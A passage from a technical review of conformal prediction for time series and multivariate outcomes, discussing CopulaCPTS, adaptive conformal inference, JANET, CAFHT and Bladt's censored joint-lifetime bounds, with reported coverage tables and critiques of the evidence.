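| One model that forecasts all 14 days at once | 90.7% | 102.3 |

Sun and Yu conclude that re-estimation is necessary for valid coverage, but the evidence is weak. If they used the same 80 test districts as in their main experiment, the 1.9-point difference corresponds to between one and two districts.

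Sun and Yu also give a small example with three steps, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first two values are always equal, so their copula is the full-dependence copula, and 90% joint coverage needs a level of 90% at each step. The third value is always the negative of the second. They report that the old levels then cover the second and third steps together only 74% of the time, but the coverage can't be below 80%, the Fréchet-Hoeffding lower bound for two levels of 90%. One-sided limits give exactly 80%, because the second value exceeds its limit 10% of the time and the third exceeds its limit a different 10% of the time. Intervals around the prediction, which CopulaCPTS uses, give 90%, because the two values have the same absolute size. The example therefore shows no loss for CopulaCPTS, but coverage would fall by ten points in an example where the sizes of the errors move in opposite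 directions.

A larger problem is that 90% coverage of every window does not give 90% coverage of the whole forecast. If the steps are independent and each window has two, each step needs √0.9 = 94.9% coverage. Two neighbouring steps are then covered together 90% of the time, but three are covered only 85% of the time and ten only 59%. Sun and Yu state in the appendix that the stationary version guarantees coverage over the whole horizon, but they list this as future work in the conclusion. For 14 days in windows of seven, Boole's inequality guarantees only 80% coverage if each window has 90%. They do not say whether the coverage in the table is for windows or for all 14 days. If it is for windows, the regions in the first row are smaller than those of the joint model partly because covering a window is easier than covering all 14 days.

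### One long series

All of these methods need many series from the same source. A national economy provides only one, and its successive quarters are not exchangeable.

Most methods for a single series promise something weaker than joint coverage. One that Sun describes, EnbPI, takes its interval widths from a sliding window of recent errors. Its coverage is approximately right if the errors are stationary and the dependence between distant ones fades. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about the series. It changes the allowed error rate after every step:

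α_new = α_old + γ(α − miss), where miss is 1 if the last interval failed and 0 otherwise.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 10% to 5.5%, so the next interval is wider. Each success raises the rate by half a percentage point. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(Tγ), where α_1 is the starting rate. Starting from 10%, this bound is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 19 after 100. Misses can still come in a run, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any particular ten-step forecast stays inside its region.

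English, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2024), in *JANET*, aimed for joint coverage from one series. They train the forecasting model on the first part of the series and use the rest for calibration as follows:

1. Divide the calibration part into blocks and rotate it one block at a time. The values 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 become 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 11, then 13, 14, 15, 16, 11, 12, and so on.
2. Treat each rotated version as a separate series, with its beginning as the history and its end as the outcome to forecast.
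3. Divide the forecast error at each step by a typical size for that step, which may depend on the history, and keep the largest result.
4. Use the quantile of these scores to set the region for the real forecast.

Rotation keeps neighbouring values together except where the end of the series meets the beginning. The rotated versions are not truly exchangeable, so coverage is only approximate. English and colleagues prove that coverage converges to the target as the number of versions and the training data grow, provided that the series is suitably stable over time and the forecasting model's errors become small. Their bound on the gap between coverage and the target contains unknown quantities, so it cannot be calculated for a particular series. Neighbouring rotations also share most of their values, so 40 rotations hold much less information than 40 separate series.

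They tested this on the growth of US real GDP, forecasting four quarters from the previous 48 with a target coverage of 80%. JANET covered 79% of 100 test periods. A bootstrap method, which refits the model to many resampled series, covered 78% but took 13 times as long. The Bonferroni correction covered 83%, and Scheffé's method, which assumes normal errors, covered 63%. Because the test periods overlapped, they provide far less evidence than 100 independent tests would, and the only clear result is that Scheffé's regions were too small.

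JANET can also allow a few misses. It uses the second or third largest scaled error as the score instead of the largest, and the region then misses at most one or two steps, respectively, with the stated probability. How much narrower this makes the region depends on the copula. With ten independent normal errors and a 90% target, allowing one miss lowers the per-step level from 98.95% to 94.5% and makes the intervals 25% narrower. With fully dependent errors, the intervals don't get any narrower, because a forecast that misses one step misses all ten.

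### Series that are harder to predict than others

When many series are available, some may be much less predictable than the rest. Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, give the example of a car predicting the paths of pedestrians at night, a tenth of whom are drunk. A region could reach 90% coverage by failing on every drunk pedestrian. Their method, CAFHT, does not need to know who is drunk, because it learns from each path as it unfolds:

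1. Run ACI along every calibration trajectory, which gives each one a band that widens after misses.
2. For each trajectory, find the largest distance by which it leaves its band, as a multiple of the band's width at that moment.
3. Take the conformal quantile of these numbers.
4. For a new trajectory, run ACI in the same way and widen the band by that multiple at every step.

Each trajectory has one score, so if the trajectories are exchangeable, joint coverage is at least 90% at any trajectory length. The learning rate γ must be chosen on separate data, and Zhou and colleagues use half of the calibration trajectories for this.

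They simulated 2,000 trajectories of 100 steps. In a tenth of them, the noise had ten times the usual variance. They compared CAFHT with a method that takes the largest error after dividing by a fixed scale for each step:

| Method | All | Easy | Hard | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale for each step | 90.3% | 99.6% | 6.0% | 0.308 |
| CAFHT | 89.9% | 92.6% | 65.6% | 0.163 |

CAFHT's bands were about half as wide on average and covered far more of the hard trajectories, but still well below 90% of them. In a further test, CopulaCPTS performed much like the fixed scale. When the share of hard trajectories rose from 10% in calibration to 50% in testing, which breaks exchangeability, CAFHT's coverage fell to 79.5% and the fixed scale's to 53.0%.

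Zhou and colleagues also ran CF-RNN, whose bands had the maximum possible width even with 2,500 calibration trajectories. With the Bonferroni correction for 100 steps, 999 trajectories are enough for finite bands, so the comparison is not a fair test of the correction.

CAFHT's advantage depends on having enough steps to adapt. For trajectories of five steps, it covered 13.6% of the hard ones, compared with 6.7% for the fixed scale, and its bands were slightly wider. At 15 steps it covered 24.9%. It also has to observe each step before setting the next interval. A planner who must choose a whole path now needs regions for all ten steps at once, before there are any misses to learn from. Zhou and colleagues describe an extension to forecasts several steps ahead. JANET instead predicts the scale of the errors from the history before the forecast starts, which works only if that history contains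 signs of the difficulty.

English and colleagues compared the methods on ten-day forecasts of COVID-19 cases in British districts, with a target of 90%. They used two forecasting models, a plain recurrent network and an encoder-decoder, which first condenses the history and then produces the forecast. Each cell gives coverage, then average width:

| Method | Recurrent network | Encoder-decoder |
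|---|---|---|
| CF-RNN | 92.5%, 921 | 87.5%, 691 |
| CopulaCPTS | 85.0%, 655 | 78.8%, 520 |
| CAFHT | 92.5%, 742 | 92.5%, 610 |
| JANET | 88.8%, 682 | 87.5%, 538 |
| JANET, one miss allowed | 91.3%, 593 | 87.5%, 425 |

The coverage figures are consistent with a test set of 80 districts, which would give each a standard error of about 3.4 points. CopulaCPTS, at 78.8%, is more than three standard errors below the target. This is consistent with the shortfall that its free choice of levels causes when the calibration set is small. The result is not conclusive, because coverage also varies by several points depending on which data are drawn for a small calibration set. JANET, whose guarantee is exact for independent series, covered only 85.8% in one simulated particle test.

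English and colleagues expected only approximate validity on these data because districts in a pandemic are not independent. But the guarantee requires only exchangeability, which dependent data can satisfy, so it is exact if the test districts are a random selection from the same pool and period. It does not cover the same districts a few months later.

### Outcomes that are not yet known

Sometimes the outcomes in the calibration data are incomplete. An insurer that pays an annuity to a couple needs to know how long both partners will live, but most of the couples in its records are still alive. Their lifetimes are censored, meaning the insurer knows only that they are longer than the time observed so far. Actuaries have usually modelled such pairs with a fitted copula, whose predictions are correct only if the copula and both one-variable distributions are correct.

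Bladt (2026), in *Conformal prediction regions for multivariate and censored lifetimes*, gives lower bounds for two people's lifetimes such that both people outlive their bounds with at least 90% probability. The simplest version uses the same bound for both people, so it needs only the time of the first death. This time can be calibrated like any single censored lifetime, because it is censored when either person drops out of observation.

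The time of the second death is harder to handle. Suppose the insurer follows a husband for two years and his wife for five, and she dies in year three. The insurer cannot tell from its records whether he was alive in year five. Bladt proves that if the two people can leave observation at different times, the reduction works only for statements that each person outlives their own bound. If observation ends on the same date for both, the reduction also works for the second death.

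The calibration has five steps:

1. On training data, fit a model that predicts the 10% quantile of the time to first death from the couple's ages.
2. Choose a horizon, such as five years, and keep only the calibration contracts that began at least that long before the records end. A couple in which someone died in year two stays in if the contract began early enough.
3. For each contract, the time to first death, capped at five years, is now known exactly. Subtract it from the predicted quantile to get the score.
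4. Weight each contract by the inverse of the probability that a couple of those ages has a five-year record, because the retained couples have a different mix of ages from new ones.
5. Use the weighted conformal quantile of the scores to correct the prediction for a new couple.

Coverage is at least 90% for any sample size if the weights are known and the length of observation is independent of the lifetimes, given the ages. If the weights are estimated, coverage is approximately right in large samples when either the weights or the predicted quantiles are accurate. In a simulation, Bladt made long observation more common among people with low mortality. Ignoring this reduced coverage to 87.7%. Estimated weights raised it to 90.2%, and accurate quantiles without weights gave 90.7%.

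Dependence between the two lives still affects the size of the region, although nobody has to model it. For two lives with exponential lifetimes averaging 20 years, the Bonferroni bound is 1.03 years for each life. Calibrating on the time of the first death gives a bound of 1.05 years if the lives are independent and 2.11 years if they always end together.

Bladt then analysed 12,357 Canadian annuity contracts observed for up to five years. A Frank copula fitted to them had a Kendall's tau of 0.33. It predicted 175 couples in which both deaths fell within the observation period, compared with 82 under independence and 198 in the records. These are the results for the first-death bound at a 90% target, measured on contracts with a full five years of observation:

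| Method | All | Men aged 80 or over | Women aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, all ages together | 91.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Conformal, calibrated by age band | – | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| Fitted Frank copula | 91.3% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| Censored lifetimes treated as deaths | 94.9% | 78.3% | 74.1% |

The fitted copula did as well as the pooled conformal method, but both fell short of 90% coverage among the oldest couples. Calibrating by age band brought coverage there above 90% by lowering the average bound from about a year to about eight months. The shortfall is uncertain because the two groups have only 277 and 164 contracts, with standard errors of about 2 points. Treating censored lifetimes as deaths makes the bounds too cautious overall, but a single bound for all ages is still too high for people over 80.
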